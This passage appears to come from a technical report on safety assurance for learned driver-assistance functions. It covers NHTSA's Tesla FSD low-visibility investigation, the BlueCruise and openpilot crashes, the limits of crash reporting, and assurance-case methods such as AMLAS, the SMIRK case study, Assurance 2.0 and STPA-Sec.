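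NHTSA notes that on an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that a breakthrough it called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. If true, this would address one of the conditions in the investigation, but it could not recover light that fog or dust blocks before it reaches the lens.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions, with answers due by 12 August and fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Reuters reported that on the same day NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in other Teslas, so a carmaker can be investigated when its cars react too much as well as when they react too little.

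NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is a good model for anyone assessing such a monitor. It asks for:

- the time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the monitor, with their thresholds
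- the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or airborne dust
- any change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and its effect on missed detections

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes make false alarms less annoying, but drivers can more easily overlook the alert when FSD is impaired. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It therefore asks Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including one by Elon Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

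The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written article published that day on a Chinese news site, described it as an ongoing dispute and mentioned no recall. The article adds that a version of FSD released in November adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather, but its only evidence is one owner's praise and Musk's approval.

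### Cameras alone or additional sensors

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. According to 试驾备忘录's summary, Musk's main argument is that conflicting sensor readings confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor. Tesla also developed a high-resolution radar and installed it in some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal.

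Sensors can give conflicting readings. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it can mistake reflections from bridges, signs and barriers for stationary obstacles. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable. A camera can distinguish a bridge from a lorry, at least in good light.

The argument for adding sensors is that different types fail in different conditions. Radar works in glare, darkness and most fog. Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so it works at night, but dense fog scatters them. Cost was once a strong objection to lidar, but in China its price has fallen to on the order of a thousand yuan, and cars costing around 100,000 yuan have begun to include it.

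Some people at Tesla appear to have seen the benefit of adding radar to cameras. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek, says that engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It also says Musk conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but believed that no good enough radar was available. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has demanded the tests and correspondence behind it. The title suggests that radar helps, but we would need to see the contents to judge whether it would have helped in conditions like those of the nine crashes.

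On balance, the case for a second type of sensor is stronger. A camera-only car has only the camera's own images to tell it that the camera can't see. If the car also has radar, a conflict between the two at least shows that one of them is wrong, and the car can respond by slowing gently. Musk's argument supports designing the combination carefully, but it is a weak reason to discard the radar data.

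Nobody has published a comparison of the same car with and without radar in fog and glare. Nine crashes can't replace it without a figure for the kilometres driven in those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its validation work from before and after the switch to cameras alone, which might come close to such a comparison.

### Crashes into stopped vehicles

Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free level 2 system for motorways, has both radar and a camera but failed to brake for stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes in early 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, describes both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

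In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E drove at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit and hit the first of two stopped cars, killing two people. Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash.

Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the software might otherwise brake for signs, bridges or other objects it had mistaken for stationary cars. The owner's manual does not mention the restriction. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no such speed restriction, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it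 at high speed in the dark.

Data from the Philadelphia car show that its combined radar and camera system registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before the crash, when it was about 15 metres away. The camera identified no threat, so the detection probably came from the radar. The system had low confidence that the object was a danger, so it did not request emergency braking. It requested a warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

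Both sides of the sensor dispute can cite this crash. Two sensors disagreed and the car did nothing, as Musk might have predicted, but a camera alone would have done no better because the camera reported no threat. Even immediate full braking at 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed only slightly. Earlier detection would have made a large difference. The NTSB calculates that if a car can stop just in time from 62 mph, the highest speed at which FMVSS 127 requires complete avoidance, the same car braking from 74 mph at the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. It cites a study in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

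The third case is openpilot, the open-source software used in the simulations of adversarial patches. Comma.ai sells a device that owners attach to the windscreen and connect to the car's network. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 21 September 2026, covering about 30,000 devices. In five crashes, cars with the device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

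In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the Toyota died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) says the car was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by third parties. Tests of the original software are weak evidence of how a modified version behaves. Comma.ai states that openpilot limits how hard it can brake, so it might fail to stop in time even if it detects the obstacle.

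It is not yet clear whether openpilot was in control. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car, and that in some models openpilot only steers while the factory cruise control handles braking. In those models, a failure to brake could be the carmaker's problem.

### Separating perception from attention

An investigator has to ask separately whether the system should have responded and whether an attentive driver could have done so. In San Antonio, a driver ahead of the Ford saw the same stationary Honda and changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver had a clear view for about 12 seconds. He or she looked at the road for only one second of the last five, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

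| Case | What the system did | What the driver did | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise, San Antonio | Did not brake | Looked mostly at the navigation screen | What the sensors detected, because the main module recorded nothing |
| BlueCruise, Philadelphia | Registered the stationary car 0.4 s before impact | Was drunk and probably using a phone | How early the car ahead moved out of the way |
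| FSD in poor visibility | Gave late alerts or none | May not have known that FSD was impaired | How well an attentive driver could have seen |
| openpilot | May not have detected or responded to vehicles ahead | Not established | Which system controlled the brakes |

The NTSB names the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both Ford crashes. For the San Antonio crash, it also lists the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Each crash required both the system and its human fallback to fail, so the probable-cause findings don't clear the software.

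Those two failures are not independent. Suppose a system misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and an attentive driver would fail to react to one in 1,000. If the failures were independent, there would be one crash per million encounters. But if drivers who trust the system fail to react to one in 20, there would be one crash per 20,000 encounters, or 50 times as many. Glare links the failures more directly because it can blind the driver and the camera at the same time.

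Driver monitoring is meant to keep drivers attentive, but Ford's system had two gaps. It gave its first alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, and even a brief glance at the road could restart the count. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the last 30 seconds and still spent 14 to 20 of those seconds looking away. That would have exceeded the limit in Euro NCAP's current criteria, which is a total of 10 seconds in any 30 across repeated glances.

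In Philadelphia, the driver monitor recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. A camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone, probably at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had a test driver look at a phone held there, the monitor classified the driver as watching the road every time. A carmaker that relies on the driver to compensate for weaknesses in its perception system therefore has to test the driver monitor as thoroughly as the perception system.

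### What mandatory crash reports can show

Much of this evidence began with crash reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021. Manufacturers must report a crash if a level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Investigators can find patterns in these reports, and they used them in both the FSD and the openpilot investigations.

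These crash reports do not show that the driver-assistance system caused the crash. Manufacturers must report a crash even if the driver switched the system off up to 30 seconds earlier, and at 120 km/h a car travels a kilometre in that time. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a case in which the driver had overridden FSD. This case is also a reason for caution about the three further fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), where the records list a Tesla system as engaged but redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

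The reports also don't give a fair comparison between manufacturers, because a manufacturer that hears about fewer crashes looks safer. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and Ford had submitted 35. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of many crashes, and 83% of its reports came from these notifications. Ford's system did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB called.

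Tesla's count is probably incomplete too. It told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla submitted its report on the fatal Arizona crash seven months after it happened.

Even with a complete crash count, calculating a crash rate would require the distance driven. BlueCruise drivers passed a billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Dividing Ford's three reported fatal crashes by a billion miles would give a low rate, but the crash count may be incomplete and stops at the end of 2025. The miles also come mostly from motorways, which are safer than other roads, so the national average is the wrong comparison. An IIHS study cited by the NTSB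 instead compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance functions, and found no reduction in crash rates from the automation.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes that any manufacturer with the technical means to monitor its cars be required to find and report crashes. NTSB recommendations would require new cars with level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of a crash automatically. The cars would also have to record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and which functions had faults. To distinguish a perception failure from a missed warning, they would also need to record the objects each sensor detected and the monitor's score, for longer than the two seconds that Ford's module kept in the Philadelphia crash.

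## Building the assurance case

Test results, runtime monitors and crash records need an argument to connect them to the conclusion that a function is safe enough to sell. An assurance case is that argument in writing, together with its evidence. A safety case is an assurance case concerned only with safety. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) define it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

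### Claims, evidence and doubts

Suppose a team claims that its AEB brakes without cause at most once per million kilometres. Its evidence is 3 million kilometres of driving without such an event. The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the rule of three, which depends on assumptions such as that the test roads resemble customers' roads and that nobody has changed the software since. A doubt is a specific reason why the claim could be false despite the evidence, such as a test fleet that never drove in snow. The team can resolve that doubt with more driving, narrow the claim to roads without snow, or record it as a risk it accepts.

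A full case starts from one broad claim about the car and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals, and parallelograms explain the strategy for dividing them. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence. Rounded boxes hold context, such as the operating conditions, and ovals marked A or J hold assumptions and justifications. The core notation has no symbol for doubts, so teams have to record them using an extension or in a separate list.

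### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for one learned component. It focuses on models that engineers train on labelled data before release. The method has six stages and a list of 34 items, from requirements to test logs. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made GSN template.

1. Scoping. The team starts from the hazards of the whole car and decides what the component must achieve, whatever technology it uses. A backup sensor or a supervising driver can reduce this burden, but the team has to allow for drivers who trust the system too much. The evidence consists of descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the safety requirements assigned to the component.
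2. Requirements. The team translates those requirements into something it can measure on a model. In one of York's examples, identifying pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away becomes, in part, a rule that the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Reviewers check the translation, and their findings are the evidence.
3. Data. The team specifies the data it needs and produces separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. It keeps a justification of the specification, a log of how it made the data, and the results of checking the data against the specification.
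4. Learning. Developers record why they chose this type of model and these settings, then test the model on the internal set. The evidence is the development log, the model itself and the test results.
5. Verification. People who did not develop the model test it on data that had no influence on training, and they log what they tested and why.
6. Deployment. The team puts the model into the complete system and runs it through realistic scenarios. It also lists the model's known errors and explains how the rest of the system copes with each one.

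A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis behind stage 1 is correct, so a team that had overlooked ghost braking could complete all six stages and still build a car that brakes when nothing is in its way.

### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Markus Borg and colleagues apply all six stages to their simulated pedestrian AEB. They believe theirs was the first complete, fully public safety case for a learned driver-assistance component.

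SMIRK is designed for very narrow operating conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads with clear markings, in clear daylight and with clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h.

The data specification has 20 requirements, which cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. A matrix links the data requirements to the safety requirements they support.

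The developers scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, and another 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones. They trained the network on only three adult figures. The verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of which were in the training data. One company led the model's development and another led its verification.

SMIRK's runtime monitor is an autoencoder that examines the part of the image around a detected pedestrian. If it reconstructs that part badly, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. The developers first gave the monitor the whole image. This showed promise for recognising nightfall or heavy fog, but the monitor could not pick out simple shapes such as cylinders. The final version ignores objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range.

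The table shows the main results on the verification data. The first two rows are shares of all images in that range, including a few per cent that show no pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
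| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. With its monitor, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. This may be a writing error, but an assessor would have to determine which limit applies before accepting the result.

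The monitor also impairs pedestrian detection more than the table indicates. Within 80 metres it removed 307 of 330 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, or nine for each false detection removed. Nearly all the extra misses involved the construction worker. Across all distances, missed detections of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while those of the businesswoman rose from 74 to 87. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of the images that showed him within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit.

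The developers checked that limit separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, and the results met it easily. They did not discuss the construction worker. The monitor probably rejected him because his clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. Once the monitor rejects an object as unfamiliar, SMIRK never brakes for it, even if every later image is clear.

Tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. The developers picked 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hardly slowed down. Four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, and SMIRK passed all four, as well as a slightly altered version of each. Even if those eight runs were independent, the results would be consistent with SMIRK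 failing to brake for him up to 31% of the time.

The developers acknowledge many other limits and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network has hardly any chance to mistake other objects for people. All the pedestrians share one radar signature. The assurance case does not cover deliberate attacks or other assistance functions in the same car. The developers expect the data and deployment stages to change the most for a real car.

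They still conclude that the evidence is sufficient within SMIRK's narrow operating conditions. For road workers, the published numbers don't support that.

### Alternatives to AMLAS

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts a formal part of the argument. The team must either refute each doubt, called a defeater, or accept it as a remaining risk. Steps in the argument also need justification. For instance, a team may replace "the car is acceptably safe" with "the car meets all its requirements" only if it shows that the requirements are complete and correct.

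The aim is an assurance case so strong that no credible new information would overturn it. That seems unachievable for an intrusion detector, because one newly published attack could overturn the case.

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) apply the method to software from Wayve, a British company that employs one of them. They divide a car's life into 15 steps, from collecting requirements to updating cars in use. For each step they examine the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and separately check the quality of the evidence for each. This produces at least 150 smaller cases, not counting any doubts added later, so they record them in spreadsheets.

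This method covers matters that AMLAS largely leaves out, such as whether the testers are competent. But the evidence in the published examples is mostly documents, including audit reports and testers' CVs. A manufacturer could collect all of these without learning whether its car brakes for pedestrians. The worksheets have columns for claims and evidence but none for defeaters, even though defeaters are the method's main attraction. Chen and colleagues concede that their mostly qualitative checks are not enough for complex evidence.

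ISO/PAS 8800 offers another way to organise the work. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) apply it to a neural network that estimates a battery's remaining charge. Too low an estimate could lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, a dangerous release of gas or heat. They propose adding a safety cage, a simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can suppress the network's output. ISO 26262 then covers the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 the network.

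The cage can take over all of the network's safety requirements only if it can catch every dangerous failure. In the example car, a limit on how long AEB brakes would be a partial cage against ghost braking, but no monitor that simple can detect that the network has missed a pedestrian.

Skoglund and colleagues tested the network by fixing single bits of its inputs at 0 or 1, as a broken sensor might, but they did not evaluate their monitor. Errors in the voltage signal distorted the estimates most. Fixing bits at 0 corrupted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature errors affected the estimates least, so the size of an input error does not reliably predict its effect on the estimates.

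Some injected faults had no effect because they set a bit to the value it already had. One voltage fault had no effect on a full battery but caused large errors below about 44% charge. An assessor should therefore discount injected faults that left the bit unchanged, and ask for tests across the whole operating range.

Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) criticise teams that exempt components rated QM from this work, not ISO/PAS 8800 itself. In their motorway example, they turn a single requirement, to use several kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is on a suitable road, into nine measurable ones. One of these limits the difference in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas to 2%. A similar limit on differences between kinds of pedestrian would have exposed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker.

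If the measured risk is too high, the requirements would be tightened, for instance by raising the software's minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.85. That would also make the car hand control back to the driver more often, and none of the nine requirements limits needless handovers.

For the pedestrian network in the example car, AMLAS is the most practical starting point because it leads directly to tests of the model. The team should add defeaters to the main claims and put a simple cage around the braking. The 150 smaller cases are worth the effort mainly for a manufacturer that can reuse them across many functions.

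### A case for the intrusion detector

A case for the example car's learned intrusion detector could start from the claim that, with the detector allowed to block frames, the car is at less risk from forged messages and no worse at stopping for pedestrians. This sketch divides the claim into five:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector blocks fewer than 1% of genuine brake requests | 300 automatic stops with the production version, none blocked | Too few stops on ice or during an attack |
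| It raises at most one false alarm per car per year | 900 hours of varied driving without a false alarm | Conditions nobody recorded, such as a new accessory |
| It catches forged brake requests and a silenced camera ECU | Attacks on a test bench, before and after alteration | A better method of evading it |
| If it crashes, genuine requests still get through | Forced crashes and overloads on the bench | An attacker can repeat the overload at will |
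| Another measure covers the masquerade with "no braking" | Tests of message authentication | A compromised camera ECU holds a valid key |

The last claim is included because the detector is unlikely to recognise a forged frame with ordinary content. If the team can't resolve the doubt beside that claim, a named person at the manufacturer should accept the remaining risk.

AMLAS can support only part of this case. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on a model's performance and robustness. Those requirements suit the first two claims because ordinary traffic, unlike an attacker, does not change in response to the detector.

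| AMLAS stage | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The hazard of a blocked brake request | The surroundings now include an opponent, so the team needs an attacker model |
| Requirements | Limits on false alarms and delay | "Detects 99% of attacks" has no fixed meaning |
| Data | Specifying and splitting harmless traffic | No dataset is complete for attacks that nobody has invented |
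| Learning | Development log and internal tests | Someone may have poisoned the training data |
| Verification | Independent testers and unseen harmless traffic | Unseen recordings of old attacks measure only old attacks |
| Deployment | Staged stops and timing tests | An attacker can trigger a rare error on purpose |

Verification changes the most. AMLAS protects the test by keeping the verification data from the developers, but testing against an adaptive attacker requires giving the testers access to the finished detector so they can study it and search for frames that evade it.

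A rare error can become common in deployment, because an attacker who knows what causes it can produce it on every trip. Claims about attacks should therefore include a date, and the team should treat them as expired when someone publishes a better attack method.

Another gap in AMLAS is that it focuses on labelled training data, while many intrusion detectors learn from normal traffic alone. The team therefore has to adapt parts of the learning stage even before it considers attackers.

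### Joining safety and security analysis

SMIRK's developers name joint safety and security engineering as future work. In a joint analysis, engineers start from one list of dangerous events and look for both accidental and deliberate causes of each.

One suitable method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a way to find both malfunctions and functional weaknesses. Engineers model the car's controllers, sensors, actuators and driver, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work back to the causes. An extension called STPA-Sec includes attackers. For the brake request in the example car, the analysis might begin like this:

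| Unsafe brake request | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when a pedestrian is ahead | The network misses her, or the detector blocks the frame | Someone silences the camera's ECU |
| Sent when nobody is ahead | The network mistakes a shadow for a person | A forged frame or a projected pedestrian |
| Sent too late | The processor is overloaded | Someone floods the bus |
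| Ends too soon | The camera loses the pedestrian as the car's nose dips | Forged "no braking" frames during the stop |

One measure can sometimes address both causes. In the last row, for example, the brake ECU could keep braking for a few tenths of a second after the request disappears, although this would also prolong ghost braking.

Engineers can also add attacks to a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a dangerous one. They can't just multiply the failure rates of the camera and the radar, however, because an attacker can disable them together by flooding a bus that carries data from both. For the branch that covers this attack, they should rate how feasible it is.

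Safety and security teams can share a test bench. Skoglund and colleagues note that fault injection is also called attack injection when it is used to test security. But an attacker can wait for the worst moment, unlike a sensor that breaks at random. For the battery network, that would be after the charge fell below 44%.

The two aims sometimes conflict:

- SMIRK's monitor reduces ghost braking by rejecting unfamiliar objects. An attacker could exploit this by making a pedestrian look unfamiliar in a single image, after which SMIRK would not brake for that person.
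- Message authentication keeps out forged brake requests. If a workshop replaces the camera's ECU and fails to install the key, it also keeps out every genuine one.
- A security team wants to release a patch within days. Repeating a 900-hour false alarm test with ten cars, each driven eight hours a day, takes more than 11.
- Assessors need the detector's thresholds and known errors, which would also help an attacker.

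In the third conflict, the manufacturer can release the patch at once and leave blocking disabled until the tests are finished, as after any update to the detector. In the fourth, it can give assessors full access without publishing the details, but the assurance case should not depend on secrecy. One person needs the authority to decide such conflicts. The case should record the rejected argument as a doubt, so that a later team doesn't undo the decision without knowing the reason for it.

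### Keeping the case valid after an update

An assurance case applies to one version of the car. Chen and colleagues say that a change should be followed by an assessment of its effects, regression tests, renewed verification and validation, and an updated safety case. To make this manageable, the team can record the exact model, threshold, data and hardware used to produce each piece of evidence. When one of these changes, every claim that depends on it is unsupported until someone repeats the test or shows why the old result still applies.

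For the example car, the minimum might be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights in the pedestrian network | Image tests, replayed drives, staged stops and tests of the runtime monitor |
| New threshold in the intrusion detector | False alarm tests, attack tests and genuine emergency stops |
| New camera or lens | Data collection, then all the perception tests |
| Stronger AEB braking | The limit on unwarranted braking, and the detector's response to a stop |
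| Sale in a new country | Operating conditions, data and the tests that depend on them |
| A newly published attack | Attack tests, even though the car is unchanged |

SMIRK's matrix shows how much else a small change can affect. If night driving were added to the operating conditions, the data would no longer cover them completely. The developers would have to add new images, retrain the network, set a new monitor threshold, and then repeat verification and the system tests.

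An update can introduce new failures without changing the average score. Suppose the old network missed 10 of 1,000 recorded pedestrians, and the new one detects those 10 but misses 10 others. The team has to investigate each of the 10 new failures.

Kilometres driven with the old version don't count directly towards the new one, but a manufacturer can rebuild that evidence quickly by running the new version in customers' cars without letting it control the brakes. If 10,000 cars each drive 40 kilometres a day, they cover 3 million kilometres in about a week. Reviewing every occasion on which the new version would have braked may take longer.

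Skoglund and colleagues point out that training data reflect only the conditions in which they were collected, so the manufacturer has to keep checking that those conditions still apply. It should also decide in advance what will trigger re-testing. If the case allows one false alarm per car per year, 10,000 cars should produce no more than about 27 a day. If they produce 60 a day for a week, the claim no longer holds, even if the original test supported it.

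### Confirmation bias

Critics object that assurance cases encourage teams to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. The people who write a case usually work for the company that wants to sell the car, and their task is to show that the car is safe. Chen and colleagues, citing Leveson, add that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) helps people arrange an argument but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Some teams draw the GSN diagram to document decisions they have already made.

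The best-known example of a flawed safety case comes from aviation. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger.

One reply is to rely on independent review. SMIRK's reviewers first inspected the documents separately, and the developers then used a capture-recapture method to estimate how much work remained. In its simplest form, if two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ problems, m of which are the same, the estimated total is

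N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If two reviewers find 20 and 15 problems, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. They have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. But the formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. If neither reviewer thinks to ask about construction workers, the estimate doesn't account for that problem.

SMIRK had two formal inspections and a separate verification team, but the conflicting 1% and 3% limits still reached publication. An independent adviser had endorsed the work on Nimrod, too. Independent review helps only if the reviewers have the time, data and authority to reject the assurance case.

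The other reply is to search explicitly for counter-evidence, as Assurance 2.0 requires. The team has to write down how each claim could be false and then try to show that it is false. For SMIRK, one doubt would have been that the monitor rejects some kinds of pedestrian more often than others. The developers could have checked this without new tests, because they had already counted the misses for each pedestrian figure.

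A team can undermine this method by writing weak doubts it knows it can answer. Outsiders should therefore write some of the doubts, and the team should set its pass marks before seeing the results. For the intrusion detector, outsiders should also attack the finished product, and the manufacturer should judge them by the weaknesses they find.

The objection is a good reason to distrust an assurance case that contains only supporting evidence, but not to do without an assurance case. A manufacturer that approved its car without a written case would have the same bias, and outsiders would find it harder to detect. Readers can find SMIRK's inconsistent limit and its trouble with the construction worker only because its developers published their requirements and counts.
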